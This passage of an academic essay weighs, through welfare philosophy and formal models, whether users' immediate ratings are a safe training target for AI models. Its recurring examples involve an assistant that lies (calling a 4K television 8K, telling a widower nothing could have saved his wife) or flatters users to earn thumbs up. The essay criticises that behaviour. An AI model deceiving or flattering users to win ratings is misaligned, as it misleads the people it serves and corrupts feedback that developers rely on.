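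These doubts affect step 1 much more than step 4. Even if the businessman was as well off as his counterpart, his five stars are no evidence that his wife loved him. Similarly, the shopper's thumbs up is no evidence that the television is 8K, which is what she asked the assistant for.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), takes the deception much further. You float in a tank while electrodes give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Once inside, you forget about the tank and believe everything is really happening. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, and that this counts against any theory on which only experiences matter.

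In *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, Hawkins (2016) finds the argument weaker than is usually thought. She knew of no rigorous test of how many people would refuse to enter the machine, and those who do refuse may have reasons unrelated to their own welfare. They may fear the machine will break down, or want to know what happens to the people they love. They may also prefer what they already have. When Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine they were already in such a machine and could leave, their answers were divided and depended on what they were told about the life outside.

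Hawkins prefers a version based on an idea of Roger Crisp's, in which nobody has to choose. Molly has a wonderful life and dies at 100. Her twin, Polly, is put in a machine at birth and has exactly the same experiences. If Molly's life was better, Hawkins sees two possible explanations. One is that the facts weren't as Polly wanted. She wanted to visit Japan, for example, but never went. The other is that Polly didn't know the truth about her life.

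Polly's case is a bigger problem for ratings than the businessman's. His wife and his partners know the truth and could tell him, so a later rating might differ from an earlier one. No one will ever tell Polly, so her rating in hindsight would be as high as her others. In the formula above, *s* is 0 and *b* is 1 for Polly, and an assistant that treated every user this way would get only positive ratings.

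Users can learn after a chat whether what they believed was true, as when a television arrives or a program crashes. But some beliefs that an assistant encourages may never be tested this way, such as a writer's belief that her unpublished novel is brilliant. In those cases, delaying the rating may achieve very little.

Hawkins adds that Polly's life could be worse than Molly's but still better than the real life of someone who is poor, ill and alone. A critic of ratings can likewise admit that a pleasant false belief is worth something to the person who has it.

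### The reply that believing is enough

The strongest reply from the theory of well-being rejects step 1. Heathwood reaches this reply through an example in Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). You meet a stranger who seems to be dying, and you strongly want him to be cured. You never meet again, and he is later cured without your knowing. On the simplest desire theory, his cure makes your life go better, which is hard to believe.

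Heathwood concludes that fulfilment has to register with the person, and he ends up with a theory on which only the registering matters. He calls it subjective desire satisfactionism. A person benefits whenever she wants something for its own sake and believes at that moment that she has it. The benefit equals the strength of the desire, and if she believes she doesn't have it, she is worse off by the same amount. Her welfare over a whole life is

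$$W=\sum_{\text{believed fulfilled}} i\;-\sum_{\text{believed unfulfilled}} i$$

where *i* is the strength of each desire. Heathwood argues that this is also the best form of hedonism, because being pleased about something just is wanting it and believing that you have it. Al Gore, he notes, was for a time delighted to have won an election that he hadn't won.

He answers the deceived businessman case too, by arguing that such lives rank high in welfare but low on other scales, such as dignity and achievement. He accepts that we are right to think less of the life, but denies that the man himself was worse off.

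*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a middle position, that people benefit only when they get what they want and are aware of it. The table applies these views to the shopper's desire for an 8K set, assuming she rates the shop by whether she thinks she got one.

| What happened | Her rating | Better off on the standard desire theory? | Better off if believing is enough? | Better off if she must get it and be aware of it? |
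|---|---|---|---|---|
| The set is 8K and she believes it | Up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The set is 4K but she believes it is 8K | Up | No | Yes | No |
| The set is 8K but she believes it is 4K | Down | Yes | No | No |
| The set is 4K and she knows it | Down | No | No | No |

Her rating matches Heathwood's theory in every row. If he is right, a sincere rating tracks exactly what benefits her when she gives it, so the objection fails as an argument about welfare.

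The awareness view, one of several with an experience requirement, starts from the same thought about the stranger but doesn't support ratings in this way. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, bases his hedonism on the idea that something can benefit or harm you only if it affects your experience. That rules out benefits you never notice, such as the stranger's cure. But a defender of ratings must also claim that a false belief benefits you as much as a true one, and many philosophers who give experience a central role reject that claim. Hawkins explains that L. W. Sumner, for example, holds that you must be happy to be well-off, but that you are worse off than you think if your happiness rests on false information.

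Heathwood's theory also gives only limited support to immediate ratings, because *W* is a sum over time. Suppose the shopper's desire has a strength of 5 and we count each day separately. She believes for three days that she has an 8K set, which adds 15. Then the 4K set arrives and she minds for thirty days, which subtracts 150. Her thumbs up reflected only the start of this period. Similarly, Heathwood holds that drinking from a polluted river is good in itself, because it quenches a thirst, but bad overall, because the drinker gets sick.

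The theory favours the false answer only if the shopper goes on believing it. Heathwood observes, about a birthday party, that giving someone the music he wants is the best way to ensure he thinks he is getting it. That is probably true of music, but less clearly true of an assistant that supplies much of what a user knows about the subject. A developer that took *W* as its target could help the shopper by sending her an 8K set, or by making sure she never found out that hers was 4K.

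### Users who want the truth

Many users would object to being fooled, whatever its effect on their welfare under Heathwood's theory. Parfit considers a man who strongly wants others not to deceive him. Preference-Hedonism counts only preferences about what a person can detect by introspection, so it is enough that the man believes nobody is deceiving him. The rival Success Theory counts all his preferences about his own life, so deception is bad for him even if he never discovers it.

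Heathwood's theory has the same implication here as Preference-Hedonism. If the assistant lies well, the shopper believes it has been honest, so her desire for honesty counts as satisfied along with her desire for 8K. This is consistent, but it gives user sovereignty little support. The shopper wanted a real 8K set and a truthful assistant. If a developer knows that she got neither, and still counts her thumbs up as a success on the grounds that believing is enough for her, it is judging her welfare by a theory she would probably reject, and so acting as a designer paternalist while claiming to defer to her.

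A defender of ratings could argue, without appealing to welfare, that a user's rating counts because it is hers. But if she would withdraw it on learning the facts, it is hard to see how holding her to it respects her.

Heathwood also describes an optional revision for readers who think deception makes a life worse. On the revised theory, believed fulfilment is worth more when the belief is true. The shopper's three happy days would then have some value, but less than three days with a real 8K set.

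A developer can often avoid choosing among these theories, because none of them implies that a false belief that she has an 8K set is better for the user than an equally confident true one. If the assistant can satisfy her either way, it should get her an actual 8K set. The theories disagree when the truth is unwelcome. If the shop has no 8K set at her price, Heathwood's original theory can favour a falsehood that she never discovers. The standard desire theory gives no reason to prefer the falsehood, and it gives a reason against it if she wants honesty for its own sake.

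### The unsafe bridge

A developer that accepts the objection would stop counting a thumbs up as a success when it rests on a false claim. Defenders of user sovereignty may call this paternalistic, since the developer would be telling users that they weren't served well when they believe they were.

Mill discussed a similar case in *On Liberty*. An official sees a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. The official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, Mill thought, an adult in full possession of his faculties should be warned and then left to decide, because only he can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk.

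The official may act because the bridge is certainly unsafe and it is clear what the traveller wants. The shop case is just as clear, because the product sheet shows that the set is 4K and the shopper asked for 8K. The developer also does much less than the official, since it only declines to train the assistant to repeat the answer and doesn't stop her from buying anything. During the chat there is time to warn her, so the assistant isn't justified in doing more than telling her that the set is 4K.

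Joel Feinberg drew the standard distinction between soft and hard paternalism. He allowed interference with a dangerous choice when someone needs time to find out whether it is voluntary. He and others doubted that the soft kind counts as paternalism, because it protects people from things they haven't really chosen.

In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), Feinberg imagines a patient who asks for a drug and a doctor who refuses because it would harm the patient. If the patient replies that the drug is harmless, they disagree about a fact, and the doctor is better placed to settle it. If the patient replies that he knows about the harm and thinks the pleasure is worth it, they disagree about what matters in his life, which medical training doesn't qualify the doctor to decide.

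Ratings can hide the same difference. Imagine two people who give a thumbs up to an assistant that praised their weak business plans. One now believes that his plan is sound and is about to borrow money for it. The other knows that hers is weak but wanted encouragement before rewriting it. Discounting his rating corrects for his false belief that his aim was met, whereas discounting hers replaces her aim with the developer's. Because the ratings are identical, the developer would have to read the conversations or ask the users to find out which case is which.

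### Advice about marriage and grief

Facts are harder to separate from aims when the question is more personal. A woman tells an assistant that her husband is cold and secretive, and asks whether she is right to leave him. It agrees with her, and she clicks the thumbs up. She may be wrong about him, but the assistant has heard only her side, and the developer has nothing like a product sheet to check her account against. The developer could still train the assistant to point out smaller errors, such as treating one late evening as good evidence of an affair. "Cold" is harder to correct because the word partly describes him and partly judges him, so correcting it would mean taking a view on how warm a husband ought to be.

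The distinction is also hard to draw because people want many things only as a means to something else. Heathwood's example is wanting to turn on a CD player to hear the Pixies. We can criticise such a desire without questioning the person's deeper aims, by showing that satisfying it won't get her what she wants. If the woman wants to leave only because she thinks it will make her happier, telling her that it won't looks like correcting a factual mistake.

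But a developer could treat almost any aim this way. If it thinks that marriages are usually worth saving, it can decide that a user who wants to leave hers really wants to be loved, and that leaving is a mistaken means. It could also decide that the shopper only wanted a sharp picture, so the 4K set served her well. Each time the developer replaces a stated aim with a supposedly deeper one, it finds more to correct and relies less on what the user said. A reasonable limit would be to consider only the deeper aims that the user has stated herself. The assistant can ask the shopper why she wants 8K, and if she says it is for the picture, it can tell her that she may not see a difference.

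Waiting for a hindsight rating may not settle the marriage question either. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, where he would be glad of either choice. His gladness can't show that he chose the better evening, because he would also have been glad if he had chosen the other. The woman might likewise be glad of her choice whether she leaves or stays. Parfit suggests comparing how strong the feelings would be in each case, but the developer will see only how she feels about the choice she makes.

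Grief raises a different problem, because a bereaved person may not know what he wants from an answer. Suppose a widower asks whether his wife would have lived if he had called the ambulance an hour earlier. She probably would have, but the assistant tells him that nothing could have saved her, and he gives the answer a thumbs up. If he wanted the truth, he has only believed fulfilment, but he may have wanted comfort, which he did get, or both.

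If the developer marks this answer as a failure, it is deciding that his interest in the truth outweighs his interest in comfort. That may well be right, and a developer can also have its own reasons for refusing to build an assistant that lies to the bereaved. But it shouldn't describe the decision as only a correction of fact. The assistant could also avoid both the lie and the blunt truth. It could tell him that he acted on what he knew at the time and ask whether he wants to go through the medical details, though he might rate that answer lower than the lie.

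He might instead ask the assistant to talk to him in his wife's voice. He knows it isn't her, so there is no false belief to correct. A developer that refuses because it thinks the voice will prolong his mourning is judging what is good for him. If after some months he begins to believe she is really there, the developer again has a false belief to correct.

### Implied flourishing and stated preferences

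Some researchers want developers to do more than correct facts. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that assistants should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. The researchers come from several universities and AI companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One of their reasons is that what people prefer often differs from what is good for them. Users may prefer flattery to the truth, or a quick answer to real understanding.

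They know that this could become paternalistic. They distinguish consented guidance, where users authorise an assistant to help them live up to their own higher goals, from what they call "technocratic imposition", where someone else defines or enforces those goals for them.

They then ask when an assistant might acceptably resist what a user says she wants for the sake of her implied or longer-term flourishing, and what should happen if its assessment of her flourishing contradicts her own. They also ask who has the standing to define flourishing, and suggest users, communities, companies and democratic institutions as candidates. They leave all of these questions open.

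The answer depends partly on whether the user stated the longer-term goal or the developer inferred it. Laukkonen and colleagues also propose training assistants to resist, when necessary, short-term preferences that conflict with the user's stated long-term goals. Suppose a student has told her assistant that she wants to learn Spanish, and one evening she asks it to do her Spanish homework. If it reminds her of the goal and offers to help her work through the exercise, it is appealing to her own aim. If she says that tonight she just needs it done, Mill's rule for uncertain dangers suggests that the assistant, having given its warning, should let her decide.

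Parfit's example of an addictive drug shows why a developer might want to go further. Someone offers to inject you with the drug, which brings neither pleasure nor pain. You will wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, which you can always satisfy at once. If we add up satisfied desires, the injection makes your life better, a conclusion Parfit finds implausible. He would count only "global" preferences, which concern a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole, and you would prefer overall not to be an addict.

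Adding up ratings has the same flaw. A lonely user might talk to an assistant every night and give every conversation a heart, while wishing he didn't depend on it. He has no false beliefs and gets the conversation he wants each night, so the objection about believed fulfilment doesn't apply to him. If he has told the assistant he wants to rely on it less, the developer can act on his word. If the developer infers the wish from his usage, it may be right, but it is replacing his verdict with its own guess.

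Some of the measures Laukkonen and colleagues suggest would require guesses like this. They propose that a user's shift from impulsive to reflective desires may be a sign of flourishing. Someone has to decide which desires are impulsive, and Laukkonen and colleagues themselves warn that hidden assumptions about the good life can enter a system this way.

Their distinction gives the least guidance about a user who has never stated a long-term goal. The developer can ask him for one, but he may answer that he understands how much he relies on the assistant and likes things as they are. The developer would then have no false belief to correct and no other goal of the user's to appeal to, and changing the assistant for his sake anyway would be hard paternalism.

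## Standards based on what a better-informed user would say

A developer that wants to correct for users' false beliefs without replacing their aims can ask what a user would say about an answer if she knew the facts. Philosophers and economists have developed several theories of well-being by asking the same question about whole lives. These theories judge what is good for a person by her own values, but disregard her judgments when they depend on ignorance. This seems a fair compromise between user sovereignty and its critics, but the better-informed user is often hypothetical, so someone else has to work out what she would say.

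### Keeping the user's values and improving her information

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist Harsanyi starts from a principle he calls preference autonomy, which holds that the final test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants. He accepts that people sometimes want things that are bad for them, but thinks this can only mean that what they want conflicts with their own deeper preferences. Manifest preferences are those a person's behaviour shows, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and was in the best state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi would count only her true preferences towards her good.

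Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, later gave the example of Ron, who has pneumonia. Ron wants medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best available, but it would do little against his type of pneumonia. His informed preference is for medicine A, because he would want it if he knew the medical facts.

The shopper's case is similar, but it is less certain what she would want once she knew her set was 4K. She might pay more for a real 8K set, or she might decide that 4K is good enough given the higher price of 8K. So the developer can know that she got a bad answer without knowing which purchase would have been best for her.

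Harsanyi's standard can yield different results for different people. If a drug addict decides after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, Harsanyi treats that as his informed preference, even if he often gives in to the urge. If another addict reflects just as carefully and decides to keep using it, Harsanyi accepts that too. Most dying patients presumably want their painkillers, but Freud refused strong ones because he wanted to think clearly.

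The philosopher Richard Brandt (1979) counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton adds a step by asking what a person would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid information about herself and her circumstances and made no mistakes in reasoning. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, uses an uneducated labourer to show why this step matters. A fully informed version of the labourer would know the joy of proving theorems and might want to spend his evenings on them, but this would do little for the labourer as he is. Railton asks instead what the informed man would advise the labourer to want.

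In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) explains why it is attractive to tie a person's good to her own motivations. If her good were unconnected to anything that moved her, it would be hard to see why she should care about it.

L. W. Sumner starts from people's actual judgments of their own lives. As Petersen sets out the view, a person's assessment of her life has authority unless she is uninformed about something that clearly matters to her, or her values result from something like coercion or indoctrination. She is well informed when no further information would change her assessment. If she discovers that others deceived her, she decides for herself how to judge the years before the discovery. The deceived businessman could conclude that his life had been a farce, or that it had been great anyway, and Sumner thinks neither reaction is the only correct one. In *Welfare,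 Happiness, and Pleasure*, Sumner likewise leaves each person to choose between bitter truth and comfortable delusion. Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, objects that Sumner's conditions lead to an extreme form of subjectivism.

The best-known version in policy comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who say in *Nudge* (2008) that they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

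Anyone who applies these theories to ratings has to choose how much to improve in a user besides her information. Suppose the woman who asked whether she was right to leave her husband was furious with him when she clicked the thumbs up. If the developer may correct only her factual beliefs, her anger is no reason to discount the rating. On Harsanyi's account it could be a reason, because strong emotion can hinder rational choice. The developer would then have to decide whether her anger hindered her judgment or was a sound response to the way he treated her.

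Sumner's condition about values matters more for a different woman, whose husband has spent years teaching her to expect very little. She describes her marriage, the assistant tells her that it sounds normal, and she gives a relieved thumbs up. Even if she knows every fact about how he behaves, Sumner could deny that her rating has authority, and that seems right. But a developer that decides whose values are really their own could discount almost anybody's rating.

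### Asking later, briefing first or predicting

A developer can get an informed verdict by asking the user for a hindsight rating. It can also tell her the facts before she rates, to get what might be called a briefed rating. Or it can predict what an informed user would say without asking anyone, which gives a predicted rating. The table places these three ratings between full deference to the user at the top and full substitution of the developer's judgment at the bottom.

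| Guide | Who gives the verdict? | Where do the facts come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | The user | The chat and what she already knew |
| Hindsight rating | The user | What happens to her afterwards |
| Briefed rating | The user | What the developer tells her |
| Predicted rating | The developer, on her behalf | What the developer thinks relevant |
| Developer's own view | The developer | What the developer thinks relevant |

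In the television case, the three middle standards will usually agree. Researchers have tested hindsight ratings on shoppers like her, and the developer's main decision is when to ask. She may not have read the label yet on the day the television arrives, and after two months she may have forgotten what the assistant told her. The developer could get a briefed rating by showing the television's resolution above the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. To predict her rating, the developer needs only the product sheet, and any outsider could check the prediction in a minute.

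Even here, the developer has some choice about what the briefing includes. Besides the resolution, the developer could tell her that hardly anything is filmed in 8K and that few people can see the difference from a sofa. Suppose both claims are true. She might then forgive the assistant and keep her thumbs up. If the shop also earns more on 4K sets, it has obtained the verdict it wanted from a real user without telling her anything false.

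The developer has far more discretion when the woman asks about leaving her husband. If she leaves, her hindsight rating will depend on when the developer asks for it. After one year she might be lonely and short of money, and say the advice was terrible. After five years she might have come to value her independence, and say it was the best advice she ever had. Petersen finds a gap in Sumner's theory here, because it doesn't settle which verdict has authority when a person is well informed both times but changes her mind because her values have changed. The developer therefore partly determines the verdict by choosing when to ask, and it will probably ask early because it can't wait five years to train its next assistant.

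To get a briefed rating, the developer has to decide what to put in the briefing. It might want the user to consider how her husband would describe the marriage. It could also give her figures on how people feel some years after separating, or a list of the warning signs of a controlling partner. All of this could be accurate, and each item would push her in some direction. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, without knowing that the two of them are incompatible and the marriage is doomed. A briefing should contain facts like this. Sobel can stipulate that the couple is incompatible, but a developer has no record of which couples are.

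Briefing users at least leaves the final decision to them. A developer that only wants to correct ignorance should defer to users once they know the facts. Experimenters have tested whether people who overrule others defer once those others are informed.

To predict her verdict, the developer must guess what her husband is like, how her life would go if she stayed and if she left, and how she would weigh the two. It has little evidence on any of these, so it will rely on what people like her tend to say, or on its own opinion of marriage. If it then describes the result as her own better-informed judgment, she can't prove it wrong, because the developer can attribute any disagreement to something she doesn't yet know.

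Harsanyi acknowledged that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly, and that we often lack reliable information even about people's manifest preferences. He suggested estimating what others would want by imagining ourselves in their position, with their tastes and upbringing. He warned that this easily goes wrong, as when someone who hates seafood judges a fish lover's dinner by their own disgust. Sensible people, he added, make subtler mistakes of the same kind. A developer predicting how an informed user would feel about her marriage could easily make such a mistake.

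### Whether the informed self speaks for the actual one

Some philosophers doubt that the informed self would be a good guide even if we could consult her. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises two objections to it, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review.

Rosati first argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that an informed adviser may care about different things. For example, someone who freely points out her friends' faults may lack empathy. Her informed self would need empathy to grasp fully how the friends feel, but she may not care that this empathetic self wants her to stop. Norlin compares her to a person who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order the pie.

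The woman deciding about her marriage could give a similar answer. To understand what leaving would be like, her informed self would have to know how it feels to live alone for years, and might have come to love solitude. That self's advice to leave would be sincere and well informed, but the actual woman could reasonably reply that it comes from someone with different tastes.

Rosati also argues that a fully informed adviser may be impossible. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness, unlike choosing between two flavours of ice cream, changes what a person is able to appreciate. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no settled personality from which to prefer either. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related point that the limitations full-information theories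 remove play a fundamental part in shaping how we value things at all.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also points out that her arguments apply to theories that require complete knowledge of a person's options. They may not apply to a theory based on what a person would want if she knew as much as she is capable of knowing. Rosati herself appeals to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

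In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers another of Rosati's objections, that full-information theories identify people with their current motivations and so deal poorly with the question of what kind of person to become. He replies that personal ideals are among a person's motivations. On this view, if a user has told her assistant that she wants to become more patient, a developer could treat that as one of her present aims, even when she asks for help with an impatient email.

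Norlin's reply saves the standard for most ordinary ratings. The shopper only needs to know the resolution of the television she bought, not to have experienced every possible life with every possible television. But the reply limits developers who want to use the standard more widely. The less information the standard adds, the more the informed user resembles the actual one, and the less often a developer can appeal to her judgment to override what actual users say.

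Shemmer raises a difficulty that remains even if the informed adviser is possible. Suppose John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. We can't infer from this what is good for the neighbour. An informed self might likewise want things for the actual self that suit only the informed self. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means trying to promote someone's well-being, which is the idea the theory was supposed to explain. So the adviser needs some further standard for turning her own desires into good advice, and Railton's theory doesn't provide one. When a developer predicts what a better-informed user would say, the developer will presumably supply that standard.

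Shemmer suggests that the adviser should give only advice she could in principle justify to the actual self, or at least to somebody the actual self has good reason to trust. Anything else is an imposition rather than advice. For example, an informed self might convert to a religion when the facts permit the conversion but don't require it. It would be unreasonable for the actual self to convert merely because the informed self did. Shemmer argues that with this limit the theory no longer matches our ordinary idea of well-being, but the limit looks sensible as a rule for developers. The shopper can accept "You asked for 8K and this set is 4K" as a reason. Telling the woman in the other example that a better-informed version of her would have stayed with him gives her no reason unless the developer can also say what that version knows.

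### Which facts count

Under Sumner's test of being well informed, the relevant facts are those that would change the person's verdict. The test is sound in principle but hard to use, because a developer has to choose the facts beforehand, and nobody knows which ones would change a user's verdict until she has heard them. The developer could reduce its own influence by giving only facts about what the user asked for and letting her request more. It would tell the shopper the resolution, and add the remarks about sofas only if she asked whether 8K is worth having.

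Some users would prefer not to know. Petersen imagines that the deceived businessman doesn't want to hear about certain parts of his life, because the news might spoil his happiness. He guesses that more people would then hesitate to say that the man's life lacked welfare. The woman might want advice about separating but not want the assistant to speculate about whether her husband had an affair. A developer that briefs her anyway to get a more accurate rating is putting its need for data before her wishes. It might be justified in warning her of some danger, but the justification would be her safety, not the accuracy of the rating.

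Informed verdicts can also miss harm that immediate ones record. In another of Petersen's cases, a stranger points a gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away. The gun was a toy, and you would not have been afraid if you had known. Petersen argues that on Sumner's theory we can't say you were badly off during those ten seconds, though they were among the worst of your life. Similarly, an assistant might convince someone for a whole evening that his headache is a brain tumour. He still suffered that evening, even if he learns the next day that he is healthy. If he had clicked thumbs down while he was frightened, the click would have recorded real harm, even though his fear was based on a false belief.

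### The inner rational agent

More facts may not help when a person's preferences depend on how a question is put. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and said at what price they would sell it back. Both groups could go home with the same things, but the median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

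Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have preferred if she had reasoned properly. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They argue that it assumes each of us contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Nobody has explained how this agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

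To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine a man called SuperReasoner. He has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact in his memory, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe is more likely to choose cream cake in a cafeteria if it is at the front of the counter. The researchers see no reason to assume that the cake's position wouldn't affect SuperReasoner's choice too, since Joe made no error of fact or logic when he noticed the cake and wanted it.

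Ratings could vary in the same way. A writer might give a blunt critique of her story a thumbs up in the morning but would have given it a thumbs down late at night, even with the same facts. A developer that treats the morning rating as the true one may be right that people think better after sleep, but it has no hidden verdict of hers to check that rating against.

Beck (2023) replies in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* that preference purification does not require an inner agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural view, a purified preference need not be one that some hidden reasoner already holds. This seems a fair answer to the charge of bad psychology, but the developer still has to choose, because a person can usually make her attitudes fit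 together in more than one way. For example, a student could consistently value the mug at $3 or at $7.

Infante and colleagues concede that some mistakes are uncontroversial. Energy companies sell the same gas and electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can safely assume that they would rather pay less for the same thing, because the tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of anyone's opinion. The television example is similar, because a television's resolution doesn't depend on opinion either. Staying married can't be ranked above leaving in that way, so the objection applies fully to a predicted verdict on the marriage.

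They also describe a proposal for doctors who must treat an unconscious patient. The patient once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about which medical risks he would take, and the proposal gives the doctor a formula for correcting them. Its designers prefer to interview patients face to face and let them reconsider, and offer the formula for cases where inconsistency remains. A developer is rarely in the doctor's position, because it can usually ask its users directly.

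### A mode that users choose

Anderson and colleagues propose an opt-in mode that would let users decide which standard applies to them. The default would still be training on immediate preferences, which suits tasks such as coding and summarising, and users could choose the mode for personal matters. A user of this mode picks a role for the assistant. A concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her and a coach challenges her. When the assistant disagrees, its reasons should come from her own stated goals or from the evidence, and she can overrule it, change the goal or switch roles.

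Their example is a user who keeps asking what someone's ambiguous romantic signals mean. Each time, the assistant tells her that the other person is probably just busy. Any one of these answers may be fine, and she would rate it well. But over several weeks the answers can keep her from facing the truth, and no rating of a single answer would reveal this.

Anderson and colleagues suggest three signals for training the mode, which differ in cost. The most expensive compares whole conversations by how they turned out, favouring those that left people with less regret or more clarity. This is a kind of hindsight rating, so the developer must wait for the results. A cheaper signal comes from a model that predicts the outcome from part of a conversation. The cheapest scores each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty, though researchers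 would still have to check that these features lead to outcomes that matter. So a developer that wants to save money will rely less on users' own verdicts and more on predictions and theories about them.

The opt-in weakens the charge of paternalism, because if the woman has chosen a coach, an assistant that questions her account of her husband is doing what she asked. Anderson and colleagues compare the mode to a therapist and a mentor, which fits, because people seek them out. Their other comparison, to a parent who refuses a child candy, works against them. Infante and colleagues use nearly the same case, a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate, as an example of open paternalism, because the child's wish for chocolate isn't a mistake.

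A user who chooses a role for the AI also doesn't thereby choose the standard, because the provider still decides which outcomes the coach's training rewards. Anderson and colleagues list several, including less regret, progress towards goals, more accurate beliefs and better relationships. But the woman more or less wanted to know whether leaving her husband would count as a better outcome for her relationships. For studies, they suggest measures including the Satisfaction with Life Scale, on which people judge their lives as a whole, and which therefore stays close to Sumner's view. They also suggest the PERMA Profiler, which scores people on fixed dimensions such as relationships and accomplishment, so anyone who relies on it accepts its list of what matters. The mode would also include limits to protect other people and shared facts. These may be good limits, but they don't come from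 the user's own interests.

Her power to overrule the assistant is therefore important. Harsanyi gives a reason to value it in a passage about moral rules that would regulate every minute of our lives. He assigns a value *V* to choosing freely, in addition to the value *W* of the outcome. An option with a worse outcome is then just as acceptable as the best one if

$$W_{\text{worse}}+V\ \ge\ W_{\text{best}}$$

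The same formula can be applied to advice. Suppose the coach's plan would be worth 10 to the user and her own plan 8. If the value of deciding for herself, *V*, is at least 2, the coach has no case for insisting. A developer that tried to estimate *V* for her would again be predicting her verdict, so it is simpler to let her override the advice. However, she can override only what the assistant tells her, not the training that made it likely to give that advice.

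Anderson and colleagues admit that an opt-in doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and the framing of the interface can still steer users. A provider that calls one setting "well-being mode" implies that the other is bad for people. "Coach" is a more attractive name than "critic", though both could describe the same behaviour. The users who most need the mode may never find it if it is off by default, but turning it on by default gives it to many people who haven't chosen it.

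As in Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria, the order of the options can change what people choose. Some users will pick whichever mode comes first in the menu, coach or concierge, so they have no settled preference about the standard for a developer to defer to. Anderson and colleagues ask providers to disclose what each mode is optimized for, and want someone to audit the defaults and labels. An auditor could vary the names and the order at random and count how many users switch. If a large share did, their choice of mode would be weak evidence that they had agreed to be challenged.

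## Formal models of when deferring to ratings is safer

Computer scientists and economists have built mathematical models of how ratings go wrong and of when correcting people does more good than harm. Whether these models support deferring to users depends partly on what "safer" means.

### Four senses of "safer"

A guide is safer on average if following it leaves users with a smaller loss per request, relative to the best answer they could have had. Most of the models measure this loss.

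Someone who worries about rare disasters may prefer a guide that makes every user slightly worse off to one that is nearly always right but occasionally leads an assistant to tell someone to stop taking their heart medicine.

A guide can also be safer because people can detect and reverse its errors. A shopper can read a television's label and return the set, but a couple can't easily undo a divorce.

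Finally, a guide can be safer because it gives less power to one party, which matters even if that party makes no errors.

### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define a user's utility by what happens after the chat. The conversation ends at time *k*, and she then acts for another *N* steps, which could be days. Her utility is

$$U=\sum_{t=k}^{k+N}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t;\theta)$$

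where *s* is the state of the world, *a* is what she does, θ stands for her preferences, and *r* is how good that state and action are for someone with those preferences. The number γ is below 1 and gives later steps less weight.

Nobody knows *U* when the chat ends, so a rating given then depends on a prediction. Let *z* be the user's state of mind at that point, and let EU(*s*, *z*) be the utility she can expect if the world is in state *s* and she acts as a person in that state of mind would. Then

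$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(z)}[\,EU(s,z)\,]\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim w}[\,EU(s,z)\,]$$

Foresight value averages over the states the user believes possible, *b*(*z*), while hindsight value averages over the states that a separate model of the world, *w*, makes likely. The assistant's words affect *z* and therefore the user's beliefs, but they need not affect *w*.

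In their shop, Liang and colleagues score a purchase that fails the customer's requirement as −1 and no purchase as 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the $1,438 8K television scores 1 and the $1,860 one scores 0.77. Suppose the shopper is about to buy the $1,010 set and thinks there is a probability *q* that it is 8K. Her foresight value is *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, which is 0 at even odds. If the assistant assures her that the set is 8K and *q* rises to 0.95, her foresight value rises to 0.9. The hindsight value stays at −1 because the set is not 8K.

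The assistant can still raise hindsight value by changing her beliefs, but only if the new beliefs change what she does. If it tells her that the cheap set is 4K and she buys the $1,438 one instead, the hindsight value rises from −1 to 1.

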